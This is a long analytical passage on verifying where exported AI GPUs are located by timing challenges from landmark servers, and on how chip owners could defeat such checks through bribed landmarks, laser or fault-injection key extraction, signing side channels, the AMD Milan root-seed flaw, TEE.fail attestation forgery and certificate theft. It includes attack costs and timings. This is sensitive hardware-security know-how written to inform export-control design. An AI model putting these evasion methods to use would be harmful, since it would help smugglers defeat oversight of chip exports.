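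The owner of the chip in Shenzhen could bribe the operator of the Singapore landmark to report a response time of one millisecond. Suppose an honest landmark in Kuala Lumpur also sends a challenge. The chip is about 2,500 kilometres away, so the reply takes at least 25 milliseconds, which places the chip within a circle around Kuala Lumpur with a radius of at least 2,500 kilometres. Singapore is well inside that circle. The honest result therefore doesn't contradict the false one, because it fits a chip in Singapore with a slow connection as well as it fits a chip in Shenzhen. Even a hundred more honest landmarks might not contradict the false result if their response times were also long.

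For this reason, one landmark can deceive a verifier that overlaps all the circles and accepts whatever area remains. It would be safer to require quick replies from several landmarks near the claimed site, run by organisations that are unlikely to collude. The owner would then have to corrupt all of them, or enough to meet the verifier's threshold.

The IAPS proposal would use a method by Sheng and colleagues that tolerates a certain fraction of dishonest landmarks. It would also run the landmarks' measurement software in trusted execution environments, so that each landmark could attest that nobody had altered its software. Like a chip's attestation, this would not establish where the landmark was.

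An error in a landmark's recorded position can do as much damage as an error in the measured time. If a landmark is recorded as being in Singapore but is actually in Shenzhen, it will correctly measure a one-millisecond reply from a smuggled chip nearby, and the verifier will draw the circle around Singapore. Renting servers from cloud companies to use as landmarks, as IAPS suggests, saves money, but the verifier must then rely on the companies to say where the servers are.

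The verifier can check landmarks' recorded positions by timing signals between them. If two landmarks are supposedly 300 kilometres apart, a signal in fibre needs at least three milliseconds for the round trip, so a reply after one millisecond shows that at least one record is wrong. A slow reply is uninformative, for the same reason as with a chip. To confirm where a landmark is, the verifier needs either a quick reply from it to another landmark that the verifier already trusts, or a site inspection. Inspecting a few hundred landmarks is much less work than inspecting every data centre with exported chips.

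### What a network would cost

IAPS's 2024 report estimated that the system would cost less than $1 million in total, including several years of operation. It assumed several dozen landmarks at most, each costing about $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. The report called these server prices extremely tentative. At those prices, fifty landmarks would cost between $375,000 and about $1.1 million over three years.

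Later estimates are much higher. Transformer attributes to IAPS a figure of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, the same range that Avellar and Grunewald give. The total is higher because it assumes more landmarks and a yearly price per server about four to twelve times the earlier one. Transformer adds that the H100 demonstration's use of Google's service suggests landmarks could run on existing infrastructure, saving money and time.

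Even the highest of these estimates is small compared with the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro indictment. But the estimates don't include what a government would have to pay for its own equipment and guards if it could not trust rented machines.

IAPS expects that chip owners would also have to change their network settings to let the landmarks' messages through, because firewalls normally block such messages from outside. A chip may fail the test even if it is where its owner says it is, so the proposal recommends repeating the measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only after a consistent pattern of suspicious results. Investigators could then examine the packet's route or ask the owner's internet provider how it directs the traffic, which may reveal that the chip is in the right building but has a bad connection.

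## Attacks that take the key from the chip

A computer in Singapore with a cloned key passes any timing check, so a location claim depends on premise 2, that the device key exists in only one chip. The chip's owner has the best opportunity to copy the key, with years to work on the chip in a private building and thousands of identical chips to practise on. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that location checks will succeed only if chips contain private keys that their owners cannot read, and lists how to achieve this among its open research questions.

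Chipmakers built the protections around today's device keys mostly for confidential computing rather than location claims. Confidential computing shields a cloud customer's data from the people who run the machine. A dishonest cloud employee has limited time with a server, and a colleague may notice if they take it apart.

### What Nvidia and AMD exclude

Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists "Basic physical attacks" among the threats that the GPUs' protected mode addresses and puts "Sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. Its example of a basic attack is an interposer, a device inserted between two components to record or alter the traffic between them. The paper doesn't define a sophisticated attack, but opening the GPU's package presumably counts as one, since Gu and colleagues describe that as outside the threat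 model. Accordingly, Nvidia designed the H100 to encrypt data that leaves the package but not data in the memory inside it.

The white paper also discusses side-channel attacks, which use information a chip leaks unintentionally. It covers access through the server's management controller and the GPU's performance counters, both of which the protected mode restricts. It makes no claim about the chip's power use, electromagnetic radiation or timing during signing, which are the channels that matter most for a device key.

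The GPU destroys the keys that encrypt a customer's data when it resets, but the identity key stays in the fuses, so an owner who wants to copy it can keep trying for as long as the chip lasts.

AMD makes a similar distinction. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains the company's system for protecting virtual machines. AMD doesn't trust the cloud company as the operator of the software, but does trust it, as the physical host, not to attack the silicon. Asad and colleagues argue that recent physical attacks such as TEE.fail confirm that AMD was right to put these attacks outside the threat model. That position is reasonable for a customer choosing a reputable cloud company, but in a location check the physical host is the suspect, and a regulator can't exclude an attack just because it is difficult to prevent.

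### What a successful attack gives the owner

Researchers who report breaking a chip's security may have copied one chip's key, found a method that works on every chip of that model, or run their own code inside the chip without extracting the key. These outcomes affect a location claim very differently.

If the regulator keeps a register of individual chips, someone who copies one chip's key can use it to hide only one missing chip. A regulator that learns of the theft can remove the key from its register, or ask the maker to revoke the certificate, without affecting anyone else.

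If the method works on every chip of a model, the regulator can no longer rely on premise 2 for any of them. A signature from an honest owner's chip looks the same as one made with a cloned key, and the regulator doesn't know which owners have used the method. Revoking the certificates would disqualify every chip of that model, including those still where they should be.

An attacker who runs code inside the chip but can't extract the key has broken premise 3, that the chip is running the expected firmware. The effect on the location claim depends on how the landmark measures the response time. If the clock runs until the signed answer arrives, the challenge still has to reach the chip and the answer still has to travel back, because only the chip can sign. The distance limit still holds, apart from any time the attacker saves by signing faster than the verifier allowed for.

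Distance bounding is more vulnerable to this attack, because the attacker's code could pass the chip's secret bits to a computer in Singapore before the timed exchange ends. Leaving the signature inside the timed exchange gives a larger circle, but one that doesn't depend on the firmware keeping a secret from the host. A regulator that worries more about firmware flaws than about precision might prefer that design.

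### Reading a stored key with a laser

Silicon lets infrared light through, so an infrared microscope can examine a chip's circuits from the back, where no metal wiring blocks the view. Engineers use these microscopes to find faults in new chips. Krachenfels, Kiyan and colleagues used one to read keys (*Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks*, 2021).

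A key in fuses or flash memory can be hard to read directly, but the chip has to load it into ordinary memory cells before using it. The laser reads this working copy. An attacker would normally also have to find the key among millions or billions of transistors, which can take specialists a long time. Krachenfels and colleagues automated that search by training image-recognition software on a practice chip whose keys they chose themselves. They tested three older or simpler chips:

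| Chip | Manufacturing process | Size of one memory cell | Time per image | Time for all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xilinx Kintex UltraScale, a programmable chip | 20 nm | 2.8 × 3.1 micrometres | 2 minutes | 20 hours |
| Intel Cyclone IV, a programmable chip | 60 nm | 7 × 9 micrometres | 3 minutes | 25 hours |
| Texas Instruments MSP430, a microcontroller | 180 nm | 2.5 × 1.9 micrometres | 13 minutes | 94 to 178 hours |

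On the Xilinx chip, 150 images were enough to locate all 256 bits of the key. This took five hours at the microscope and almost five more on a desktop computer. Further training to read the bits took about two hours. Since chips of the same model share a layout, an attacker would do this work once and then need only one or a few images of each additional chip.

That would make it a repeatable method, but Krachenfels and colleagues did not test the last step, extracting a key from a separate victim chip. They measured how accurately the software read new images. They expected the differences between two chips to be smaller than the noise in their measurements, which is plausible, but the result is still a first demonstration.

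Cost is unlikely to stop a well-funded smuggler. Krachenfels and colleagues cite earlier work that built one kind of laser set-up for around $100,000, and failure-analysis laboratories around the world already own such equipment. *Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation* demonstrated laser extraction from a programmable chip's key memory. It also proposed a low-cost protective circuit that works even when the chip has no power, and reported tests of a prototype. Such a circuit has to be included in the design before manufacture, so it can't protect chips already in use.

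Attackers can also get into a chip with electron microscopes and focused ion beams, which can cut and rewire circuits. Specialist companies use these tools to reconstruct whole designs, but the work is slow, expensive and often destructive. Destroying the chip would defeat a smuggler's purpose, which is to keep using it in Shenzhen while a device in Singapore answers location checks with the copied key. Attackers can still use destructive methods to study a few chips and look for a less damaging way to read the keys from the rest.

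### Making a security processor accept the wrong firmware

In fault injection, an attacker disturbs a chip's voltage, clock or circuits to cause an error they can exploit. The most useful error during start-up is one that makes the chip accept firmware without a valid signature from the maker.

In 2021, Buhren, Jacob and colleagues attacked AMD's secure processor, a small processor inside the company's server chips that signs their attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes how they disturbed the voltage during start-up, loaded their own firmware and extracted the secrets from which the signing keys are derived. The attack worked on three generations of AMD processors, Zen 1 to Zen 3. It required opening the server, but the main tool was a hobbyist microcontroller board that costs a few tens of dollars.

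The attacker gets code running inside the chip and ends up with a copy of its key. Each chip has a different secret, so the attacker has to repeat the physical work for every chip, but not the research. AMD's threat model excludes the attack because it requires physical access. In 2023, a group including three of the same researchers used similar techniques against the TPM that AMD builds into consumer processors. They needed two to three hours with a machine and about $200 of parts.

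The published result closest to an attack on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs is one on the Tegra X2, an Nvidia processor used in cars and robots. In *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021), Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues used voltage faults to reactivate a start-up mode that Nvidia had reserved for its own testing and disabled before sale. This let them run code with the highest privileges, and they extracted the start-up code and the keys that decrypt later firmware.

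A key for decrypting firmware doesn't identify a particular chip, so nobody could use it to impersonate one in a location check. But the attack shows that disabling a factory feature with fuses did not keep an attacker out. Nvidia could not repair the start-up code in chips it had already sold.

### Learning the key while the chip signs

A chip can leak its key gradually through the way it signs. If signing takes slightly less time when a secret number used in the signature is small, an attacker who times thousands of signatures may be able to calculate the key.

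In *TPM-FAIL* (2020), Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues extracted signing keys from Intel's firmware TPM and a separate TPM chip made by STMicroelectronics. Software running on an Intel machine recovered a key in 4 to 20 minutes, with no special equipment and no need to open the case. In another test, the researchers recovered a key from a server over a fast network in about five hours. The STMicroelectronics chip had passed a formal security evaluation. Intel issued a firmware update, and STMicroelectronics produced a corrected version of its chip.

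Thomas Roche's *EUCLEAK* (2024) exploited electromagnetic radiation instead. His main target was Yubico's YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to online accounts that contained an Infineon security chip. The attack needed physical possession of the device, about $11,000 of equipment, a few minutes of measurements and about a day of computing. It recovered the signing key for an account, which allowed an attacker to clone the device for that account. Infineon's software had contained the flaw for 14 years and had passed about 80 high-level security evaluations. Yubico replaced the software in new devices, but owners could not update the old ones.

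These two attacks matter because a location scheme makes the chip sign often, and an owner can also request attestation reports whenever they like and measure the chip each time. On the H100, the attestation key signs every report, so anyone who copied it could answer location checks without the identity key. If the chip derives the attestation key from fuses set at manufacture, as Gu and colleagues describe, a firmware update might stop the leak but would not replace a key that somebody had already copied.

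### The root seed of AMD's EPYC Milan

AMD designed its version-bound keys to limit the damage from firmware flaws. In its earlier systems, each chip signed reports with one permanent key, whatever firmware version it ran. An attacker could install an old, flawed version, extract the key and forge reports that appeared to come from the latest version.

EPYC Milan, AMD's third generation of server processors, introduced a different key for each firmware version. The chip starts from a secret in its fuses, the root seed, and applies a hash function repeatedly:

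secret for version 255 = root seed

secret for version *n* − 1 = H(secret for version *n*)

This calculation covers one part of the firmware. The real system runs three such chains in succession, for the bootloader, the firmware that protects virtual machines, and the processor's microcode. The first code to run, which is permanent, is supposed to calculate the secret for the installed version and hide the root seed from all code that runs later.

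Suppose version 5 has a flaw that reveals its secret, and AMD corrects the flaw in version 6. Anyone who has the secret for version 5 can apply the hash function to get the secrets for all earlier versions. Getting the secret for version 6 would mean running the function backwards, which nobody knows how to do in practice. A verifier that accepts only version 6 or later can therefore ignore the leak.

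DICE also gives corrected firmware a new key, but it derives the key from a hash of the code, whereas AMD uses only the version number. AMD chose this so that a chip with newer firmware could still produce the keys for older versions, which lets a machine return to an earlier version when necessary. In both systems, the security of every derived key depends on the initial secret.

Shen and Qin extracted that secret using software alone, by combining two flaws. The first is in the permanent start-up code, and AMD had disclosed it in 2021 without technical details. It let them run their own code on the secure processor, but only as the lowest firmware version. At this point, the version-bound keys still worked as intended, because the secret for the lowest version cannot be used to calculate the others.

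The second flaw was in the fuses that hold the root seed. AMD had prevented later firmware from reading the seed but not from writing to the fuses, and Shen and Qin found two ways to use this to recover the seed. They could then calculate the signing key for any firmware version, including versions that AMD had not yet released. Accepting only the newest firmware therefore gives no protection against reports forged this way.

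The attacker needs administrator-level control of the server and the ability to replace the firmware in its flash memory, both of which the server's owner already has. Shen and Qin used a commercial server board with an EPYC 7413 processor and replaced the firmware through the board's own management controller. They give no total time or cost, but the attack doesn't require laboratory equipment or opening the case. They also published the source code, so anyone repeating the attack can skip most of the research.

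The researchers reported the first attack to AMD on 6 January 2026, and AMD asked them to keep it confidential until 12 May. They reported the problem with the fuses on 8 April. AMD replied three weeks later that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because the second attack depended on the first, which used a flaw that AMD had already disclosed.

That answer gives too much weight to the age of the first flaw. AMD can't change the start-up code in Milan processors, and no mechanism stops an owner from reinstalling the old bootloader. According to Shen and Qin, AMD's 2021 response was to stop distributing encrypted firmware and raise the version number, so that verifiers could recognise and reject the vulnerable state. This worked only while the root seed stayed secret, because an attacker who has the seed can sign as any version.

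AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors have an additional check that prevents the first attack. For future designs, Shen and Qin suggest protecting the fuses against writing. They also suggest a DICE-like calculation, which would block one of their two routes to the seed but remove the convenient way to return to older versions. The calculation would not help after the seed had leaked, because the attacker could put the hash of approved firmware into it.

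If a location scheme relied on Milan's own signatures, an owner could use this attack against it repeatedly. Each processor has its own seed, so the owner would have to attack each one separately, but that is far easier than putting each one under a laser. A regulator could no longer solve the problem by requiring an update, and would have to either stop accepting these processors' signatures as evidence of identity or find other evidence to support them.

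### How far the results apply to Hopper and Blackwell

None of these studies extracted a device key from a Hopper or Blackwell GPU, so none shows that premise 2 is false for Nvidia's current GPUs. Tee and Happel say only that somebody with an ion beam or laser microscope could potentially extract one, and the work they cite concerns other chips. The lack of a published extraction is limited reassurance, since a smuggler or intelligence service that had succeeded would have good reason not to publish.

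The laser results are the hardest to apply to Nvidia's GPUs, which come from a much finer manufacturing process than any of the three chips that Krachenfels and colleagues examined. More importantly, the memory cells in those chips were all larger than the light's wavelength of about 1.3 micrometres. Even the 20-nanometre Xilinx chip used unusually large cells for its key. A key in densely packed modern memory would be harder to read because infrared light blurs details much smaller than its wavelength, although better lenses help. Nvidia has not published the size of the cells that hold its device keys while the chip uses them.

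The training method also requires a practice chip whose key the attacker can choose. Nvidia burns the identity key into the H100 at the factory, so an owner can't load a series of known keys. Even an owner with thousands of GPUs to practise on wouldn't know any of their keys. They would need a development chip, another secret in the same memory, or a different way of interpreting the images.

Fault injection may in principle transfer more easily, because it can exploit a step that every secure processor needs, the check on whether to accept the next piece of firmware. The success against the Tegra X2 doesn't show that the H100 would fail in the same way, since the two have different designs and Nvidia has had time to add defences. It isn't clear from the public descriptions whether the newer chips detect voltage faults or whether skipping one check would expose the key, and a useful test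 would establish both.

There is even less evidence on side channels. Signals from a busy GPU's other circuits may mask the faint signals from its security processor, but the owner can leave the rest of the chip idle. The Infineon chip's long certification history suggests that a regulator should ask for tests of the exact chip and software rather than assume a certificate is enough.

Gu and colleagues provide some direct evidence about software attacks on the H100. They read every address in the main window through which the host can reach the GPU's control registers, about 4.2 million reads. With protected mode on, only 1,042 returned a value other than zero or an error. They also found that the host could observe the timing and some unencrypted labels of messages between the driver and the GPU. None of this gave them a device key. But they tested the interfaces from outside and could not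 inspect the firmware on the security processors, where a flaw like Milan's would be.

The Milan flaw remained unexplained for more than four years, from AMD's brief disclosure to the first public demonstration of an attack. A location scheme has to protect a GPU's key for as long as the GPU is worth smuggling, so a good security record in the first few years is not enough.

### What it costs per chip

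The cost of extracting a key from one chip can be misleading, because most of it may be research that the attacker never has to repeat. Let F be the one-off cost of equipment and research, N the number of chips, m the labour for each chip, p the chance of ruining a chip and V the price of a replacement. The average cost per chip is then roughly

F/N + m + p × V

Take $30,000 as a round figure for the price of a data-centre GPU. Suppose that research and equipment cost $1 million, that the labour costs $1,000 per chip, and that one chip in twenty is ruined. These figures are assumptions, since nobody has published the cost of such an attack on a Hopper or Blackwell GPU, but they show how much depends on scale:

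| Chips | Average cost per chip | Share of a $30,000 chip's price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,002,500 | 3,342% |
| 10 | $102,500 | 342% |
| 100 | $12,500 | 42% |
| 1,000 | $3,500 | 12% |
| 10,000 | $2,600 | 9% |

A smuggler would compare these costs with the extra amount a buyer in a restricted country will pay. If that is $15,000 per chip, the attack breaks even at 80 chips. If the research costs $10 million, it breaks even at 800 chips, which would fill only 100 servers at the common eight GPUs per server. The Super Micro case involved thousands of servers. A government that wants the chips for military use may not need to make a profit.

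O'Gara and colleagues point out that some limits on AI hardware fail if an attacker compromises just a few chips. For example, a few altered GPUs might pass data between two clusters that are supposed to stay separate. A location scheme that registers each chip's individual key is harder to defeat this way, because a smuggler has to extract the key of every smuggled chip. A scheme that checks only whether Nvidia made the chip lacks this advantage, since the smuggler could use one stolen key for all of them.

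The work needed to extract each key is therefore an important part of the defence. If removing the cooler, exposing the silicon and reading the key took half a day, one laboratory set-up running continuously would need about 500 days for 1,000 chips. More equipment would shorten this, but the chips would lose value while they waited. Damage matters even more, because if the process ruined half the chips, the expected loss would be $15,000 per attempt, enough to wipe out the smuggler's premium in the example. A package that erased the key when opened could cause such losses.

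A software attack like the one on Milan avoids nearly all of these costs. It needs no microscope, carries little risk of ruining the chip and can run on many servers at once. Once the code is public, later attackers don't have to pay for the research either. With F close to zero and $100 of labour per chip, copying the keys of ten GPUs would cost about $1,000, which even a small dealer could afford.

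## Attacks through the host processor and the maker's certificates

A smuggler who cannot copy a GPU's key may still be able to attack the host computer. In most servers the GPU has no network connection of its own, so its reports travel through the host's main processor (CPU). The software that receives the landmark's challenge usually runs on the CPU too. Such an attack can mislead the verifier about which machine the GPU is in, even if the GPU's key stays secret and all its reports are genuine.

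Nvidia's protected mode also depends on the CPU. Gu and colleagues explain that it works only with a protected virtual machine, which the CPU shields from the server's operator. A full check therefore combines the GPU's report with one from the CPU. The CPU's report covers the virtual machine's start-up, and its signature traces back to Intel or AMD. *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for running AI models on protected processors, describes the two signing chains, which share no keys.

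Designers combine the CPU and GPU reports in different ways. Intel's attestation service collects them independently and puts both results in one token. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that places the GPU's report inside the CPU's, in a field reserved for user data, so that the CPU's signature covers both. *C8s* (2026), a design for managing protected machines in a cluster, also includes the GPU's evidence in a combined report. In all three, the verifier's belief that the GPU belongs to that machine depends on the CPU's side.

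### TEE.fail

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company disclosed an attack through the host processor. Their paper, *TEE.fail*, describes how they recorded the traffic between a server's CPU and its DDR5 memory, the type that current servers use. They built the recording device for under $1,000 from second-hand equipment, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, and a server's owner has both.

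The CPU encrypts protected data before sending it to memory, but the encryption is deterministic. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposed defence, explains that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result until the encryption key changes. An observer can therefore see when a value repeats without decrypting it. While the CPU computes a signature, the pattern of repeated values depends on a secret number in the calculation. Chuang and colleagues recovered a key by watching a single signing operation. Goodin (2025) reports in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that the attack takes three minutes.

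Intel told the researchers that it could not change the memory encryption in existing CPUs through an update, so updating the server doesn't help. Intel's earlier system for personal computers used encryption that varied with every write, but it covered only a few hundred megabytes, and a server may have to encrypt a terabyte. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic as of 2026.

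### The keys that the attack obtained

Press accounts are loose on this point. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* mentions keys from both Intel's and AMD's systems without distinguishing their purposes, and Goodin calls the Intel key an attestation key. The researchers' own account is more specific:

| Key | Did they obtain it? | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Intel provisioning certification key | Yes, from a fully updated machine | Certify new attestation keys and forge Intel reports |
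| A program's signing key in an AMD protected virtual machine | Yes | Sign as that program |
| AMD's own attestation key | They report no extraction | |
| Nvidia GPU's identity or attestation key | No | |

Intel certifies a provisioning certification key for each machine, and that key certifies the attestation key that signs the machine's reports. Anyone who holds the provisioning certification key can create an attestation key on an ordinary computer, certify it and use it to sign any report. The forged reports work for both TDX, Intel's system for protecting whole virtual machines, and SGX, its older system for protecting single programs. The attacked machine had Intel's "UpToDate" status, so even a verifier that required the latest firmware would have accepted the forgeries.

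The AMD result is narrower. Chuang and colleagues recovered a signing key from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, running in a protected virtual machine on a Zen 5 processor. That key belonged to the software inside that virtual machine. A separate attack by Shen and Qin did obtain the seed of AMD's attestation keys, but on the older Milan generation of processors.

This device fits between a memory module and its slot. It could not reach the GPU's keys because the H100's memory is inside the GPU's package and has no slot.

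### Why the GPU's report did not expose the substitution

The researchers tested their forged Intel reports on dstack, a toolkit for running applications in TDX virtual machines. They paired a forged report with a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer. Two applications, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a chat interface for a language model, passed Nvidia's attestation while their work ran unprotected. The researchers wrote on their website that they did not own a GPU, Goodin reports.

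Everything in the Nvidia report was true, and it came from a real GPU in protected mode with approved firmware. But Nvidia's report does not identify the virtual machine using the GPU, so it did not conflict with the forged Intel report. The customer had inferred from the Intel report that the GPU was attached to their own virtual machine.

Nvidia told Goodin that physical controls, in addition to protections such as Intel's TDX, reduce the risk to GPUs. The attack had just defeated TDX, so security depends mostly on the physical controls. Those may be enough in a cloud company's guarded building, but in a location check the suspect decides who can enter the building.

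### WireTap, Battering RAM and Intel's position

Two attacks on servers with older DDR4 memory had become public a few weeks earlier. WireTap, from the same two universities, recovered a key for forging SGX reports. It took under 45 minutes and less than $1,000 of hardware, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a device that KU Leuven says cost less than €50. The device makes two memory addresses point to the same location, which gives the attacker access to protected data.

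Intel replied that, as it had stated in 2021, its server memory encryption does not cover attacks with such devices. It said it would not issue a CVE, the standard public record of a vulnerability, and told relying parties to understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust. Intel kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice published on the day of the disclosure, and listed the affected products as fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and the Xeon 6. AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations, for the same reason.

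Intel's position is consistent, but it leaves a gap in the combined system. Nvidia's white paper lists the use of traffic-intercepting devices as one of the basic attacks its protected mode addresses. However, that mode relies on CPUs whose makers exclude attacks using the same kind of device on the memory bus from their threat models.

It also asks relying parties for information they may have no way to get. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that standard attestation doesn't let a customer verify where the machine is, so the customer can't verify whether its operator has much reason to tamper with it. Chuang and colleagues recommend location verification as one defence against their own attack. A location scheme that relied on TDX could not provide that defence, because an owner with a stolen Intel key could forge the location evidence too.

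### What a stolen CPU key does to a location check

Suppose a GPU registered in Singapore is really in Shenzhen, 2,600 kilometres away, and its owner has extracted a provisioning certification key from an Intel server.

If the landmark times a response signed by the GPU itself, the Intel key does not help the owner, because relaying messages to Shenzhen still takes too long. A compromised host CPU can delay the messages, but it cannot produce the GPU's signature.

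The result is different if the timed code runs in the CPU's trusted execution environment. An approved program there answers the landmark, collects the GPU's report and sends it on with a CPU report. The owner can run an altered program on any computer in Singapore, answer in one millisecond and forge an Intel CPU report that shows the approved program. The GPU in Shenzhen then supplies a report with the right nonce and device identifier. The verifier accepts every signature and draws a circle around the Singapore computer, which has no GPU. Premises 1 to 4 of the location argument are true of the GPU, but premise 5 is false because the landmark timed the Singapore computer.

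| What the scheme relies on | Effect of the attack |
|---|---|
| The GPU's signature, inside the timed exchange | None |
| The GPU's quick reply, followed by its signature | None, if the GPU itself produces the reply |
| A timing program in an Intel trusted execution environment | The owner can forge the program's report from any computer |
| A timing program with its own signing key in an AMD virtual machine | The owner may be able to extract that key |
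| A landmark's software in a trusted execution environment | The landmark's operator can conceal altered software |

The last row affects the IAPS proposal to protect landmarks in this way. The risk is small for a landmark in a large cloud company's data centre, where customers can't open the servers they rent, and greater for a landmark that a local partner keeps on its own premises.

A stolen CPU key can also cover more GPUs than a stolen GPU key can. If the verifier registers only GPUs, one Intel key can cover any number of them. If the verifier also recorded which CPU belongs with which GPUs, an owner hiding 1,000 GPUs would need 125 Intel keys, assuming eight GPUs and one registered CPU key per server. At WireTap's 45 minutes per machine, obtaining those keys would take one technician about 94 hours, or a little over two working weeks.

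### Binding the two reports together

Placing the GPU's report inside the CPU's means the CPU signs a statement about the GPU, but the GPU still signs nothing about the CPU. To stop a machine from borrowing another computer's report, each processor would have to identify the other. They already exchange keys to set up an encrypted channel. If both reports included a hash of that exchange and the verifier's nonce, a GPU that had never communicated with the virtual machine could not supply a matching report.

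That would have stopped the borrowing in the dstack test, but it would not show that the two processors are in the same server. An encrypted channel can run across the internet, so an owner can connect a forged virtual machine in Singapore to their own GPU in Shenzhen. A stolen key isn't always necessary. Asad and colleagues note that the host controls which devices appear to be attached to a protected virtual machine, so it might present one that forwards messages to a distant GPU.

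The protected program could detect this by timing the GPU's replies itself. A reply takes microseconds over a server's internal connection but more than 20 milliseconds from Shenzhen. This check requires a clock that the host can't alter and a genuine report from the CPU, so an owner with a stolen Intel key could forge the timing measurement too.

*PRA-TLS* (2026) shows another way to establish that two protected programs are on one machine. Both programs derive a key from a secret in the processor. One encrypts a nonce and the other tries to decrypt it, which works only if their keys match. Evidence relayed from another machine fails the test. The method suits two programs on the same CPU, but a GPU has no access to the CPU's secret. Extending it to a GPU would require the server's manufacturer to install a shared secret in both the CPU and the GPU, and an owner who extracted that secret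 from the CPU could then fake the pairing.

Better cryptography on the network connection has limits too. SC Magazine UK reports that researchers tested seven ways of tying attestation evidence to the connection it arrives on. None prevented a relay in which a customer verifies a legitimate server but sends encrypted data to a malicious one. The flaw affected real products, including Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp. Such methods can show that two messages belong together, but a claim about distance still needs a timed reply from the component being located.

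Current research systems often do not address this problem. Chantasantitam and colleagues, who combine a TDX report with one from an H100, exclude both memory-bus devices and the physical swapping of GPUs from their threat model. This is understandable because they aim to prove what a machine computed, but a location scheme that copied their design would have the same gap. For location, it is simpler to have the GPU answer the landmark with its own key and to use the CPU only to relay messages, without trusting it.

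### The maker's certificate keys

Even when a GPU answers directly, the user has to trust its maker. Asad and colleagues say AMD's system replaces trust in many parties with concentrated trust in one. The user trusts AMD to have put no backdoor in the silicon, to keep its root keys secure and to distribute authentic certificates. Nvidia's customers have to trust Nvidia in much the same way.

There is no public record of anyone stealing the keys that an AI chipmaker uses to certify its devices, but related breaches have happened. In 2011, intruders at the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar issued hundreds of false website certificates, and someone used one for Google's sites to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. In 2022, intruders leaked two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates. Both had expired, but criminals still used them to make malicious software look like Nvidia's. The leak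 did not affect attestation, because code-signing keys don't certify GPUs, but it shows that Nvidia has lost control of signing keys before.

A government could also order the maker to use its keys. In 2016, a US court ordered Apple to produce signed software that would help the FBI unlock a suspect's iPhone. Apple contested the order, and the government dropped the case after finding another way to unlock the phone, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful. Goodin says it is similarly unclear whether governments could compel cloud companies to attack their own protected machines. A treaty partner of the United States would have to take this possibility seriously, but it matters little to the US Commerce Department, because an order from its own government is unlikely to deceive it.

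A register of individual device keys, made before the chips ship, protects against false certificates because a false certificate belongs to a key that isn't on the register, even if its signature appears valid. The protection disappears if the register accepts new keys based on a certificate alone, for example when an owner reports that a repaired GPU has a new identity.

### Copied secrets and altered silicon

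The register does not help if somebody copied the chips' secrets at the factory, because the copied keys are the registered ones. Something comparable happened to RSA, which sold login tokens that each contained a secret number. In 2011, it announced that intruders had taken information about the tokens, and after attackers used that information against the defence company Lockheed Martin, it offered customers replacements. Login tokens are cheap to replace, but replacing 100,000 GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $3 billion. Issuing new certificates for the existing chips would not fix the problem, because the compromised secret is burned into their fuses.

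A chip that generates its own secret protects it from being copied at the factory, provided that nobody has tampered with the chip's circuits. A hardware trojan is a deliberate change to those circuits that gives somebody a hidden advantage. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Becker and colleagues altered the electrical properties of transistors in a design based on Intel's random-number generator, without changing the visible layout. The altered generator's output still passed standard tests of randomness, but in their example anyone who knew of the change faced only 32 bits of uncertainty instead of 128. That leaves about 4.3 billion possibilities, which a computer can search quickly. If an AI chip used such a generator to create its device secret, the saboteur could try each possibility until one matched the chip's public key.

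Most of the public evidence for such trojans comes from demonstrations like this one. Secretly changing a chip at a commercial factory would take far more access than a smuggler is likely to have, so the realistic attackers are states or the manufacturer itself.

*2.5D Root of Trust* (2026) proposes a defence for processors assembled from several smaller chips. The chips sit on a shared base that carries their communications and controls which chips can communicate with each other. The base can use older manufacturing technology, such as 65 or 90 nanometres, so a government could have it made in a trusted domestic factory and buy the advanced chips elsewhere. In a location scheme, the base might also hold the device key, so that the factory making the advanced chips never had it. But the larger circuits of an older process would be easier to read with the laser methods that researchers have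 used on other chips, so the design would protect against the factory but make it easier for an owner to attack the base.

| Failure | Does a register of device keys help? | Chips affected |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or compelled use of a certificate key | Yes, if it lists only keys recorded before shipment | All chips that rely on that authority, if the verifier checks only certificates |
| Copying of secrets at the factory | No | All chips made while the copying went on |
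| Altered silicon | No | All chips made with the alteration |

The makers' layered certificates limit some of this damage. If a thief obtains one factory's signing key, the maker can revoke that factory's certificate without replacing its own root certificate. But this also disqualifies every legitimate chip the factory certified, and the maker's customers depend on those chips. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, records that in 2022 some vulnerable platforms kept their trusted attestation status for months after researchers published the flaws. A regulator that leaves revocation entirely to the maker may therefore keep accepting signatures long after it has reason to doubt them.

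## Protecting the binding when a stored key is not enough

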